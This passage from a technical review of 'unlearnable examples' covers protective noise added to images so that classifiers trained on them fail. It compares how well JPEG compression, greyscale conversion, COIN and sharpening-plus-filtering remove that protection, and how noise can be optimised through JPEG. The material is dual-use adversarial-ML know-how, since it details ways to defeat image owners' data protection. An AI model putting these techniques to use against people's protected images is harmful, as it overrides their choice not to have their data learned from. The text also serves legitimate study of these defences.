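Calling error-minimising noise "smooth" is a simplification, though. Cai and colleagues filtered the perturbed images by frequency before training, using a version of this noise in which images of the same class have similar patterns. When they removed the fine detail, accuracy was still only 24 per cent, as one would expect if the smooth part carries a shortcut. But when they removed the smooth part instead, accuracy was 14 per cent or less at every setting. At least in this version, either part was enough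 to spoil the training. Cai and colleagues' claim that existing unlearnable examples depend mainly on high frequencies fits LSP better, since accuracy on LSP rose to 54 per cent when they removed the fine detail.

### Whether the networks had learned the perturbations

Compression can restore accuracy by removing a shortcut only if the network was using one. To check this, Liu and colleagues took networks they had trained on perturbed images without any countermeasure and tested each one on clean images, images with the same kind of perturbation, and perturbed images that had been compressed.

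| Network trained on | Clean images | Perturbed images | Perturbed, then compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.77 | 99.85 | 11.89 |
| TAP | 11.63 | 100.00 | 11.33 |
| LSP | 15.29 | 100.00 | 10.06 |
| TensorClog | 87.86 | 93.79 | 24.16 |

The first three networks labelled almost every image correctly when the perturbation was present but did little better than chance when it was absent, so they had evidently learned the perturbation rather than the pictures. This learning was also specific to one method. The network trained on error-minimising noise scored 13 to 20 per cent on images with any of the other eleven perturbations.

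The row for TensorClog, one of the two weak methods, casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' view that the last column proves compression suppresses the perturbations. Its network recognised 88 per cent of clean pictures, so it did not need the perturbation, yet it scored only 24 per cent after compression. This is probably because compression adds distortions that were absent from the network's training images. Some of the fall in the other rows may have the same cause. The better evidence that compression removes the shortcut is that networks trained on compressed images can recognise clean ones.

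### Milder compression

Accuracy on unprotected CIFAR-10 images was 93 per cent at JPEG quality 90, 91 per cent at quality 50, 89 per cent at quality 30 and 85 per cent at quality 10. Exploiters would therefore prefer milder compression, but milder compression removes less of the protective noise.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues measured how well JPEG compression restored accuracy, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* repeated the measurement in 2026 with its own training set-up. Cai and colleagues also measured it in 2026, but combined JPEG with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. The table shows clean test accuracy at five quality factors.

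| Noise and experiment | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, 2023 | 22.0 | 42.2 | 54.2 | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| Error-minimising, 2026 | 25.8 | 44.2 | 55.1 | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| Error-minimising, 2026, with filter | 25.5 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 81.9 |
| LSP, 2023 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 34.0 | 42.1 | 78.7 |
| LSP, 2026 | 26.2 | 29.9 | 34.7 | 40.2 | 79.3 |
| LSP, 2026, with filter | 57.5 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

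The two experiments without a filter agree to within 4 points throughout. At quality 90, which is typical of a good photograph, both kinds of noise still protected the images well. Error-minimising noise then weakened steadily as compression increased, while LSP stayed effective down to quality 30 and lost most of its effect between quality 30 and quality 10. The rounding steps plausibly explain this drop, because LSP's flat patches put much of their strength into low-frequency coefficients, and the smallest brightness step rises from 17 at quality 30 to 50 at quality 10.

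For LSP at quality 90, accuracy was 57 per cent with the filter and 26 per cent without it. The filter alone gave 54 per cent, so JPEG added almost nothing. Cai and colleagues' figures for mild compression therefore do not measure the effect of JPEG alone, although by quality 10 the results of the three experiments are nearly the same.

Liu and colleagues write that milder compression gave worse results, which is true of seven of the eleven methods in their sweep but not of the four with fine patterns that JPEG removes easily. At quality 30, accuracy reached 89.17 per cent with autoregressive noise, almost the same as the 89.49 per cent for unprotected images. With hypocritical perturbations, it reached 90.16 per cent at quality 50. Accuracy with TAP was also slightly higher at quality 30 than at quality 10. An exploiter facing fine noise can thus avoid about half of the nine-point drop in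 accuracy that JPEG causes at quality 10, but would need some clean, labelled images to find the best setting. Without them, quality 10 is the safer choice.

When Liu and colleagues doubled the noise budget to 16 levels, JPEG-10 still brought accuracy on TAP to 84.19 per cent. Accuracy on robust error-minimising noise (REM), a variant whose surrogate undergoes adversarial training, fell from 82.28 to 76.59 per cent. For ordinary error-minimising noise, two tables in the paper give different figures, 63.44 and 84.32 per cent, so it is unclear whether the larger budget made the protection more resistant to compression.

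### Other networks and later methods

The exploiter can also use networks other than ResNet-18. In the 2023 experiments, accuracy after JPEG-10 was between 76 and 86 per cent on four other convolutional networks for every method except NTGA, for which it was between 67 and 74 per cent. On a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and compares them, accuracy was between 53 and 63 per cent. Transformers generally do poorly on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, and Liu and colleagues give no result for one trained on compressed unprotected images, so these low scores don't show that the noise survived.

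The JPEG results held up when Wang and colleagues tested twelve methods in 2026, seven of them from the 2023 set. The accuracy of 79 to 82 per cent given earlier for every method except the convolution-based CUDA was for a ResNet-18. VGG-19, an older design, reached 78 to 81 per cent on the same eleven methods. They trained each network three times from different random starting points, and the scores for those eleven methods mostly varied by less than a percentage point.

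Three of the eleven methods date from 2024, after *Image Shortcut Squeezing*. One treats the protector and exploiter as players in a game, one makes error-minimising noise more stable, and one hides other images' semantic content in the protected images. JPEG compression restored accuracy to 79, 82 and 81 per cent respectively, so these methods were no more resistant to it than the earlier ones, despite a year of further work.

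Greyscale was less consistent. For REM, Liu and colleagues reported 92.84 per cent after greyscale conversion, nearly the score for unprotected images. Wang and colleagues got 66 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* gives 69 per cent. Even in the 2023 paper, accuracy on REM was only 66 to 78 per cent for the other four convolutional networks. The 92.84 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how well greyscale works against REM. For ordinary error-minimising noise, both 2026 papers found 89 per cent, 4 points below the 2023 result.

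Two older methods resisted even harsh compression in the tests by Cai and colleagues. At JPEG quality 10, models trained on transferable unlearnable examples (TUE) reached 59.53 per cent accuracy and those trained on provably unlearnable examples (PUE) reached 54.84, compared with 82.24 for unprotected images. The quality factor made little difference for TUE, where accuracy was already 54.62 per cent at quality 90 and the low-pass filter alone had given 52.16. For PUE, accuracy rose from 23.76 per cent at quality 90 to 54.84 at quality 10, so JPEG removed some of the protection but far from all of it. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each tested twelve methods, but neither group included TUE or PUE. These results come from a single experiment that used both as baselines for a new method, but they are a reason not to assume that the 82 per cent average applies to every published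 method.

### Larger images

The average of 82 per cent comes entirely from images of 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on ImageNet, using a fifth of the training images from its first hundred classes, and JPEG-10 restored much less accuracy in that test.

| Training images | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 62.04 | 58.24 | 58.20 |
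| Error-minimising noise | 31.52 | 49.78 | 49.88 |
| REM | 11.12 | 44.70 | 18.16 |
| TAP | 24.64 | 24.30 | 44.74 |
| LSP | 26.32 | 31.42 | 30.78 |

On ImageNet, compression lowered accuracy on the unprotected images by only 4 points, less than half the drop on CIFAR-10. Yet accuracy on protected images averaged 36 per cent after JPEG, far below 58. Measured against compressed unprotected images, JPEG-10 restored 36 per cent of the accuracy that these four methods had removed on ImageNet, compared with 96 per cent on CIFAR-10. For REM and LSP, the ImageNet share was about 15 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe the ImageNet results as confirming that their approach is generally effective, which is hard to accept for those two methods.

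Choosing the better of greyscale and JPEG for each method raises the average to 43 per cent, mostly because greyscale worked on REM. The paper has no ImageNet results for greyscale and JPEG combined. Its results for NTGA and one other slow method cover only two classes, where guessing already gives 50 per cent accuracy. JPEG raised accuracy from 71 to 77 per cent for NTGA and from 65 to 74 per cent for the other method, while greyscale raised it to 83 and 85 per cent.

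Wang and colleagues also used the first hundred ImageNet classes, with images cropped to 224 pixels square. JPEG raised accuracy from 3 to 41 per cent for error-minimising noise and from 19 to 52 per cent for LSP. Accuracy for LSP after JPEG was only 31 per cent in the 2023 test, so its resistance there may have depended on how the team scaled the patches or trained the network. JPEG had little effect on REM in either test. In 2026 it raised accuracy only from 21 to 24 per cent, while greyscale raised it to 42 per cent, close to the 45 per cent in the earlier experiment.

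The effect of image size on rounding, described earlier, could explain the REM result if REM's noise is smooth. Greyscale would still remove such noise if it differed between colour channels. But image size doesn't explain the TAP result. JPEG should remove TAP's fine noise at least as thoroughly from large images as from small ones, yet TAP still held accuracy 13 points below the unprotected score. Neither team measured which frequencies the noise occupied in the ImageNet pictures, before or after compression.

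## Protective patterns that JPEG misses

JPEG compression raised accuracy to about 80 per cent against most protection methods, but only to 43 per cent against CUDA (convolution-based unlearnable dataset). Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) designed CUDA to withstand adversarial training, not compression. Perturbation-Induced Linearization and provably unlearnable examples also keep some of their effect under JPEG, though neither method accounts for compression when computing its noise.

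### A different blur for each class

CUDA blurs all the images in a class with the same small filter and uses a different filter for each class. The filter replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. For CIFAR-10, the protector fills a 3 by 3 grid with random weights between 0 and 0.3, except for a single 1 in a random position. The protector then divides each blurred image by its largest value to keep the pixels in the normal range. The method needs no surrogate and took 10.8 seconds for all of CIFAR-10, compared with 22.6 hours for robust error-minimising noise (REM). The protector keeps the filters secret, and Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the protector deletes the original images.

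A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images scored 18.48 per cent because it had learned to recognise the filters. It labelled 99.91 per cent of test images correctly when they were blurred with their own class's filter, but only 2.53 per cent when they were blurred with another class's. Loss of detail does not explain the low score, since a network trained on images that all had the same blur scored 90.47 per cent.

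These changes are far larger than the usual budget of 8 levels. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) report that the largest change to any value in a CUDA image averages 0.54 of the full range, or about 138 levels, and the blur is visible. When Liu, Chen and Zhang, who developed Perturbation-Induced Linearization, limited CUDA's changes to 8 levels, accuracy rose from 24.74 to 87.45 per cent without any countermeasure, close to the 91.45 per cent for clean data. CUDA's resistance to JPEG is therefore poor evidence about what a nearly invisible perturbation can achieve.

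A blur also differs from added noise because it multiplies the strength of each wave pattern in the picture by a factor that depends on the filter. Strong patterns therefore change the most. The table compares two filters with 1 in the centre, a weak one with 0.05 in the other eight positions and a strong one with 0.25. It shows roughly how much of each DCT coefficient remains, relative to the average brightness, for waves that vary only from left to right.

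| Horizontal frequency $u$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak blur | 98% | 94% | 79% | 59% |
| Strong blur | 96% | 85% | 50% | 4% |

The two classes differ most at the highest frequency, but a coefficient there might be only 20 in the original picture. It becomes 12 in one class and 1 in the other, and JPEG-10 rounds both to zero. At $u=2$ the original coefficient might be 300, which becomes 281 or 256. The rounding step is 50, so the decoder recovers 300 and 250 respectively. JPEG therefore removes the difference at the highest frequency but keeps the difference carried by the picture's large, coarse shapes, which fits the partial recovery to 43 per cent.

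The borders of the image may preserve another trace. *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that images blurred in this way tend to have dark edges, probably because the filter treats everything outside the picture as black. How dark each edge becomes depends on where the filter's 1 lies. With average weights, the outermost column of a flat area with brightness 120 could drop to about 49. This would move the lowest horizontal coefficient of its block by about 98, well over the half step of 27.5 at JPEG-10. It is unclear whether networks rely on the edges.

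Greyscale conversion doesn't remove CUDA's protection, because CUDA applies the same filter to red, green and blue. Converting a blurred image to greyscale gives the same result as blurring a greyscale one, so the class's filter remains intact. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy after greyscale conversion was 23 per cent, slightly lower than with no countermeasure.

### Countermeasures to the blur

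Sadasivan and colleagues tried to break their own method in two ways. Adding further random blurs during training left accuracy at 13 per cent or less. Training a network together with filters meant to reverse the blur gave at most 46.21 per cent. They concluded that the exploiter cannot invert the blur without the secret filters or some of the clean images. Later countermeasures reached much higher accuracy without inverting the blur.

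Li and colleagues began with a simplified model of two classes, in which blurring an image means multiplying it by a matrix. Accuracy rose when they made the matrices less alike within a class or more alike between classes. Their countermeasure, COIN, applies this idea to real images. For every pixel, it draws a random horizontal and vertical offset of up to two pixels and computes a new value by interpolating between the four pixels around the displaced point. This adds a different random distortion to each image without removing the class's filter.

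With COIN, a ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images reached 71.90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.10 for JPEG and 50.59 for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues got almost the same result for COIN, 72.02 per cent. COIN's advantage shrank on larger images. On a hundred ImageNet classes at 224 pixels square, COIN reached 37.80 per cent and JPEG 30.10, while adversarial training did as well as COIN. With a ResNet-50, JPEG was slightly better than COIN.

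COIN also works poorly against many other methods. In tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was only 19 per cent for error-minimising noise and 25 per cent for LSP (linearly separable perturbations). The exploiter therefore has to know which kind of protection the images carry. Li and colleagues supply a detector that adds up the pixel values along each of an image's four edges and passes the sums to a simple classifier. It separated blurred images from those with other kinds of protection in 89 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10 and over 99 per cent on a 20-class subset of ImageNet.

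Kim and Sandoval-Segura combine sharpening with a low-pass filter. Their sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by about 2.5 and subtracts about 0.375 times each of its four neighbours, which exaggerates differences between adjacent pixels. They vary these weights at random so that images of the same class are sharpened differently. They then apply a DCT to the whole image instead of to 8 by 8 blocks, set the high-frequency coefficients to zero, and transform the image back. For CIFAR-10, they keep the lowest 30 per cent of frequencies in each direction when they combine the two steps.

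| Treatment of CUDA images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25 | 17.33 | 2.68 |
| Random sharpening | 29.01 | 27.27 | 6.34 |
| Low-pass filter | 37.48 | 21.06 | 40.84 |
| Fixed sharpening and low-pass filter | 72.60 | 50.87 | 42.58 |
| Random sharpening and low-pass filter | 78.53 | 53.33 | 43.08 |
| Clean images, untreated | 94.34 | 74.41 | 81.76 |

On CIFAR-10, neither step worked well alone, but together they outperformed COIN. Kim and Sandoval-Segura stress the randomness, but fixed sharpening with the filter reached 72.60 per cent accuracy, so randomness added only the last 6 percentage points. On ImageNet, the filter accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and accuracy remained far below that for clean images. The table also shows the best filter setting for each treatment, which an exploiter would need some clean, labelled images to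 find.

CUDA thus resists plain JPEG, but an exploiter who recognises CUDA can use these countermeasures to recover most of the lost accuracy on small images and only about half on large ones.

### Patterns from a linear classifier

Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL) stays within the budget of 8 levels. Its surrogate is a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. Liu, Chen and Zhang first train this classifier $f$ on the clean images. They then hold it fixed and, in 30 small steps, compute a pattern $\delta$ for each image $x$ with label $y$ that minimises

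$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\tfrac1K\big).$$

The first term, the usual classification loss, is small when the classifier assigns the pattern alone to the right class. The second is small when the classifier gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability for $x-\delta$, the picture with the pattern removed. The protector publishes this image. Because the classifier is linear, its score for the image is the score for $x$ minus the score for $\delta$. Subtracting the pattern therefore cancels the evidence that a linear model could find in the picture, and the negative of the pattern marks the class.

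Liu, Chen and Zhang set $\lambda$ to 0.9, and the first term provides most of the protection. Accuracy was 13.12 per cent with that term alone and 90.71 per cent with only the second term, which left the images almost unprotected. The first term does not depend on the picture, and should push all images of a class towards much the same pattern.

That pattern is probably smooth. Each training step changes a linear classifier's weights by adding and subtracting multiples of the training images, so after a short training run the weights for a class look like a blurred average of pictures. Accuracy was only 17.01 per cent after greyscale conversion, so the pattern doesn't depend on colour differences. JPEG represents a smooth brightness pattern mainly in its low-frequency coefficients, where a shift shared by a class survives compression best.

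The next table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results at every quality factor tested. NTGA is the noise based on an approximation of very wide networks, and TAP is the fine-grained noise aimed at a wrong class.

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PIL | LSP | NTGA | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90.99 | 35.26 | 26.17 | 41.57 | 20.10 |
| 80 | 88.61 | 36.97 | 31.74 | 52.14 | 42.87 |
| 70 | 89.74 | 41.55 | 29.94 | 53.70 | 64.80 |
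| 60 | 89.43 | 43.64 | 33.10 | 55.97 | 72.21 |
| 50 | 87.87 | 50.87 | 34.72 | 63.48 | 78.69 |
| 40 | 88.44 | 52.05 | 40.50 | 62.24 | 82.14 |
| 30 | 87.67 | 58.37 | 40.20 | 67.31 | 84.01 |
| 20 | 87.06 | 67.89 | 54.04 | 72.97 | 84.12 |
| 10 | 83.90 | 76.71 | 79.34 | 74.64 | 83.14 |

PIL's protection weakens gradually as compression increases. Even at quality 90, accuracy is nearly three times the 12.87 per cent measured without compression, and at quality 10 it is within about 7 points of the score for unprotected images. The paper describes PIL and LSP as strongly robust to JPEG, which is fair for medium compression but not if an exploiter uses quality 10. At that setting, accuracy is slightly lower with NTGA than with PIL.

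### Whether linearity explains the resistance

Liu, Chen and Zhang propose that unlearnable examples work by making a deep network behave more like a linear model, which has less capacity to learn complex features. They test this indirectly, using the single-step attack described earlier. The attack relies on a linear approximation of the loss, so it should do more damage to a network that is closer to linear.

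In one test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with half of the images protected by PIL. An attack of size 1 (on the 0 to 255 scale) cut its accuracy from 89.73 to 45.33 per cent, a fall of 44 points. The same attack cut the accuracy of a network trained only on a clean half of the data by 28 points. All eight protection methods they tried made the fall larger, by 10 to 25 points at this attack size.

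Greater sensitivity to a linear attack is only indirect evidence of linearity, because a network that relies on faint patterns might be more sensitive to small changes anyway. Linearity also does not predict which methods resist JPEG, although the paper suggests that building perturbations on linear separability may make them more robust. TAP increased the fall in accuracy under the attack by 25 points, compared with 16 for PIL and 14 for LSP, yet compression at quality 50 raised accuracy to 79 per cent with TAP and only 35 per cent with LSP. Yu and colleagues had found that a linear classifier can also perfectly separate noise aimed at a wrong class. Resistance to JPEG seems to depend more on where the pattern lies among the DCT coefficients.

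### Conflicting results for linear patterns

Liu, Chen and Zhang, who call LSP "synthetic perturbations", describe it as one of the two methods most robust to JPEG, based on their results at milder settings. At quality 10 they got 79 per cent accuracy, nearly the same as Wang and colleagues, who found that JPEG defeated LSP.

The much higher accuracy that Cai and colleagues got on LSP at medium quality probably comes from the low-pass filter they used along with JPEG. A difference in the perturbation budget is an unlikely cause. Liu, Chen and Zhang limited the norm of the whole pattern to 1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues matched all their methods to a limit of 8 levels per value, which permits a norm of up to

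$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74.$$

A stronger pattern should survive compression better, not worse.

However, the filter weakened LSP less on other datasets than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, accuracy after training on filtered LSP images was 23 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for filtered clean images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 28 and 63 per cent. How much LSP depends on fine detail therefore seems to vary with the dataset, and perhaps with how each team generates the patches.

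### What a certificate of unlearnability covers

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) modifies error-minimising noise by randomly disturbing the surrogate's weights during training, so that the noise works for a range of similar networks. It also provides a mathematical guarantee, certified $(q,\eta)$-learnability, that caps the clean accuracy of certain networks.

The certificate starts from a surrogate trained on the protected data. The protector makes many copies, adds random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to their weights, and measures their accuracy on clean images. Suppose that a share $q'$ of the copies score no more than $t$. If someone moves the surrogate's weights by a total distance of at most $\eta$ and adds the same kind of noise, the share that score no more than $t$ will be at least

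$$q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q')-\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=0.1$, for instance, a share of 95.4 per cent around the original weights guarantees 90 per cent around the new ones. The certified learnability is the accuracy $t$, so a lower value means better protection.

The guarantee covers much less than the word "provably" might suggest. It concerns the share of randomly disturbed networks that stay below the limit, and any particular trained network could exceed it. It also applies only near the surrogate. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a total distance of 0.1, spread evenly, would change each weight by only 0.00003. An exploiter who trains a new network from a random start will normally end up much further from the surrogate than that. Compression also takes the exploiter outside the guarantee,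 because training on different images leads to different weights. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* compares certified learnability with what it calls true learnability, and finds that disturbing the weights during training narrows the gap between them.

The evidence on JPEG is therefore purely experimental. It comes from the CIFAR-10 tests in which Cai and colleagues combined JPEG with the low-pass filter. Accuracy on provably unlearnable examples (PUE) rose from 23.76 per cent at quality 90 to 54.84 per cent at quality 10. At quality 50 it was 31.73 per cent, less than half the 69 per cent for ordinary error-minimising noise.

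This advantage may not extend to other data. On CIFAR-100, the low-pass filter alone raised accuracy on PUE from 3 to 56 per cent, close to the 63 per cent for filtered clean images. Error-minimising noise protected the images better, with accuracy at 29 per cent.

### High frequency as an explanation

A common rule is that JPEG removes high-frequency perturbations and leaves low-frequency ones alone. TAP follows this rule at medium and low quality, but at quality 90 accuracy was still 20 per cent, because the rounding steps are too small to erase fine noise of this strength. CUDA is an exception because, although its filters differ most at high frequencies, its blur is so strong that the differences at lower frequencies also survive.

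The LSP result is harder to explain. LSP's flat patches consist largely of low frequencies, so by the averaging argument much of the shift shared by a class should survive even JPEG-10, yet accuracy rose to 79 per cent. The network may have learned to recognise the sharp borders between patches rather than adding up small shifts over the whole image. Coarse rounding would disrupt those borders, as would the low-pass filter that weakened LSP on CIFAR-10.

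The clearest counterexample comes from comparing PUE with error-minimising noise in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. Both methods had the same budget and gave images of the same class similar patterns. With the low-pass filter alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.60 per cent for PUE and 23.56 for error-minimising noise, so the remaining low frequencies spoiled training equally well. With JPEG-10 added, accuracy was 55 per cent for PUE and 82 for error-minimising noise. JPEG must have removed something from error-minimising noise that the filter had left in place.

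Colour is a plausible explanation. JPEG discards more colour detail than brightness detail, whereas the low-pass filter treats red, green and blue alike. The greyscale experiments showed that error-minimising noise depends heavily on differences between the colour channels. If PUE relies more on brightness, JPEG would remove less of it. Training a network on greyscale versions of PUE images would test this. Accuracy should stay low if the shortcut is in brightness and rise sharply if it is in colour.

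## Perturbations optimised to survive compression

A protector who expects the exploiter to compress the images can include compression in the search for the perturbation. For error-minimising noise, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(F(C(x_i+\delta_i);\theta),y_i\big),$$

where $C$ is the compression, $F$ the surrogate and $\theta$ its weights. The surrogate trains on compressed images, as the exploiter's network will, and the noise has to lower the loss that remains after compression. Greyscale conversion fits easily into this search because it only takes a weighted sum of three values. JPEG is harder to include because it rounds.

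### Gradients through the rounding step

Methods that build up noise in small steps need a gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a slight change in each pixel value. Suppose a DCT coefficient is 20 and its rounding step is 55. JPEG decodes it as 0, and would do the same with 19.9 or 20.1. The decoded value stays at 0 until the coefficient passes 27.5, then jumps to 55. The gradient through JPEG is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't show how to adjust the noise, even where a larger change would have an effect.

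Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced rounding with a smooth stand-in. If $t$ is a coefficient divided by its step, they use

$$\mathrm{round}(t)+\big(t-\mathrm{round}(t)\big)^3.$$

The stand-in differs from true rounding by at most an eighth, with the largest difference halfway between two whole numbers, and its slope is $3(t-\mathrm{round}(t))^2$. For a coefficient of 70 and a step of 55, JPEG decodes the coefficient as 55, while the stand-in gives about 56, with a slope of 0.22. The positive slope means that raising the coefficient would raise the result, which the search can use. The other lossy step, averaging the colour values, already has a usable gradient.

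They tested this on adversarial examples, using a trained ImageNet network and a thousand images. The table shows the network's accuracy after ten small steps that together changed each pixel value by at most 1.

| Noise computed for | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Uncompressed images | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
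| Quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| All four settings | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

Noise computed for quality 25 worked well at that setting but poorly elsewhere, even on uncompressed images. Shin and Song therefore combined the gradients from all four settings, giving more weight to the settings where the attack was doing worst. The combined noise was less effective at quality 25 than the specialised noise, but it worked at every setting.

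The result at quality 25 is surprising given the rounding calculation. A change of 1 per pixel can move a coefficient by at most 8, and the smallest half step at that quality is 10, so the noise could not have lifted any coefficient from zero. It must have changed coefficients that were already close to a switching point in the clean image. An attacker can find these coefficients separately for each image.

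The alternative is to leave JPEG as it is and approximate only the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, apply the real transformation when they compute the loss. When they work backwards to the gradient, they pretend that the transformation had left the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L\big(F(C(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_z L\big(F(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=C(x)}.$$

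Researchers call this a straight-through estimate. It is reasonable if the compressed image resembles the original, and its errors tend to average out over many steps. More generally, any smooth approximation can replace the transformation on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes, as Shin and Song do, was much less effective against some defences and useless against at least one. They examined nine published defences against adversarial examples and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their techniques defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part.

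When a defence transforms the image at random, attackers can average the gradient over many random draws of the transformation. A protector who doesn't know which JPEG quality factor the exploiter will choose could similarly average the gradient over many quality factors.

Both approximations distort the effect of rounding, in opposite ways. The straight-through estimate assigns every coefficient a slope of 1, which is the correct average where the clean coefficients spread over several rounding steps, as they often do at low frequencies. At high frequencies, where most coefficients round to zero, the true effect is almost zero, so the search may waste part of its budget there. The cubic approximation has almost no slope near any value that the decoder can recover, including zero. If noise has moved a coefficient from 0 to 8 and the step is 50, the slope is only 0.08, even though the noise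 could still reach the half step of 25, beyond which the coefficient no longer rounds to zero.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses the straight-through estimate to protect photographs against deepfake generators. It presents applying the estimate to the whole JPEG process as new, but Liu and colleagues had already tried this on unlearnable examples in 2023.

### The adaptive tests of 2023

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu and colleagues adapted error-minimising noise to greyscale, to JPEG-10, and to both, using Shin and Song's approximation of JPEG. LSP has no surrogate model, so they adapted it by redesigning its patches. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the usual limits on the noise.

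| Training images | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG-10 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 | 83.79 |
| Error-minimising noise | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 | 83.06 |
| Adapted to greyscale | 17.81 | 16.60 | 76.71 | 74.16 |
| Adapted to JPEG-10 | 17.11 | 89.18 | 83.11 | 82.85 |
| Adapted to both | 48.93 | 46.29 | 69.48 | 66.26 |
| LSP | 19.07 | 82.47 | 83.01 | 79.05 |
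| LSP adapted to both | 93.01 | 90.34 | 84.38 | 82.13 |

Adapting the noise to greyscale conversion cut accuracy after conversion from 93.01 to 16.60 per cent, without weakening the noise on untreated images. The optimisation presumably moved the shortcut from differences between the colour channels into brightness.

Adapting the noise to JPEG-10 failed. Accuracy after compression was 83.11 per cent, slightly higher than for ordinary error-minimising noise and within about 2 points of the score for unprotected images. A straight-through estimate at the same quality factor did no better, with 83.70 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the protector may need to combine several quality factors, as Shin and Song did. But a mismatch between settings can't explain the failure, because the quality was 10 in both the search and the test, and Shin and Song's specialised noise worked best at exactly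 the quality it was computed for.

Adapting the noise to both countermeasures removed much of its protection on untreated images, where accuracy was 48.93 per cent, the weakest result of any noise. After JPEG-10, however, accuracy was 69.48 per cent, lower than for any other noise in the table. Because an exploiter can try every treatment and choose the best, this noise gave the strongest protection overall. The best treatment gave 69 per cent accuracy against it, compared with 77 per cent against noise adapted to greyscale and 93 per cent against ordinary error-minimising noise.

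It also suggests that brightness matters for surviving JPEG. Adapting to greyscale alone lowered accuracy after JPEG by 5 points, even though the search did not involve JPEG. This fits the earlier observation that JPEG discards more colour detail than brightness detail.

For LSP, Liu and colleagues enlarged the patches to 16 by 16 pixels and gave all three channels the same values, so a CIFAR-10 image holds only four flat grey patches. Each patch covers four complete JPEG blocks and changes only their averages, where small shifts survive rounding well. The pattern should therefore have been hard for JPEG to remove, but networks did not learn it even without any countermeasure. Their accuracy was 93.01 per cent, less than 2 points below the score for unprotected images. The perturbation changes each pixel by about 4.6 levels, which is small compared with the ordinary differences in brightness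 between photographs. Four such shifts are probably too faint for a network to learn them instead of the content of the picture.

### How much noise JPEG-10 lets through

The rounding calculation gives one reason why the search found so little at JPEG-10. Earlier it showed that, under the usual budget, noise can lift any of 16 brightness coefficients in a block from zero. It cannot lift all 16 at once, because they share the same budget. The noise in a block has a norm of at most 64, so the squares of all its coefficients add up to at most $64^2=4096$. The four cheapest coefficients have half steps of 25, 27.5, 30 and 30, and lifting all four takes

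$$25^2+27.5^2+30^2+30^2\approx3181.$$

The next coefficient has a half step of 32.5 and would bring the total to about 4238, which is over the limit, so at most four of the 64 brightness coefficients can cross together.

The next table repeats this calculation for other budgets and quality factors, using the standard brightness table. The results are upper limits for a block in which every clean coefficient except the average is zero.

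| Budget per pixel value | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 20 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 26 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 levels | 40 | 26 | 12 | 4 |
| 16 levels | 61 | 40 | 23 | 12 |

Real pictures give perturbations more ways to survive compression, because noise can also push nonzero coefficients across switching points, and small shifts can survive on average over a class. But the search has to find these perturbations using an inaccurate gradient, and the shortcut still has to be easier to learn than the picture. At JPEG-10, the search has few strong signals to start from.

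Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels triples the limit at quality 10, from four coefficients to twelve. Liu and colleagues tested the larger budget too, with very different results:

| Noise limited to 16 levels | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG-10 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 19.32 | 80.60 | 84.32 | 82.12 |
| Adapted to greyscale | 10.01 | 12.14 | 50.14 | 52.07 |
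| Adapted to JPEG-10 | 21.63 | 64.83 | 68.21 | 81.22 |
| Adapted to both | 19.71 | 22.68 | 28.94 | 30.51 |

Noise adapted to both countermeasures did not follow the pattern of the first set of results, although the paper describes this second set as doing so. It now protected untreated images well and kept accuracy to about 30 per cent or less under every treatment. Even noise adapted only to greyscale kept accuracy to 50 per cent after JPEG. The 28.94 per cent is also far below both of the paper's conflicting figures for ordinary error-minimising noise at this budget.

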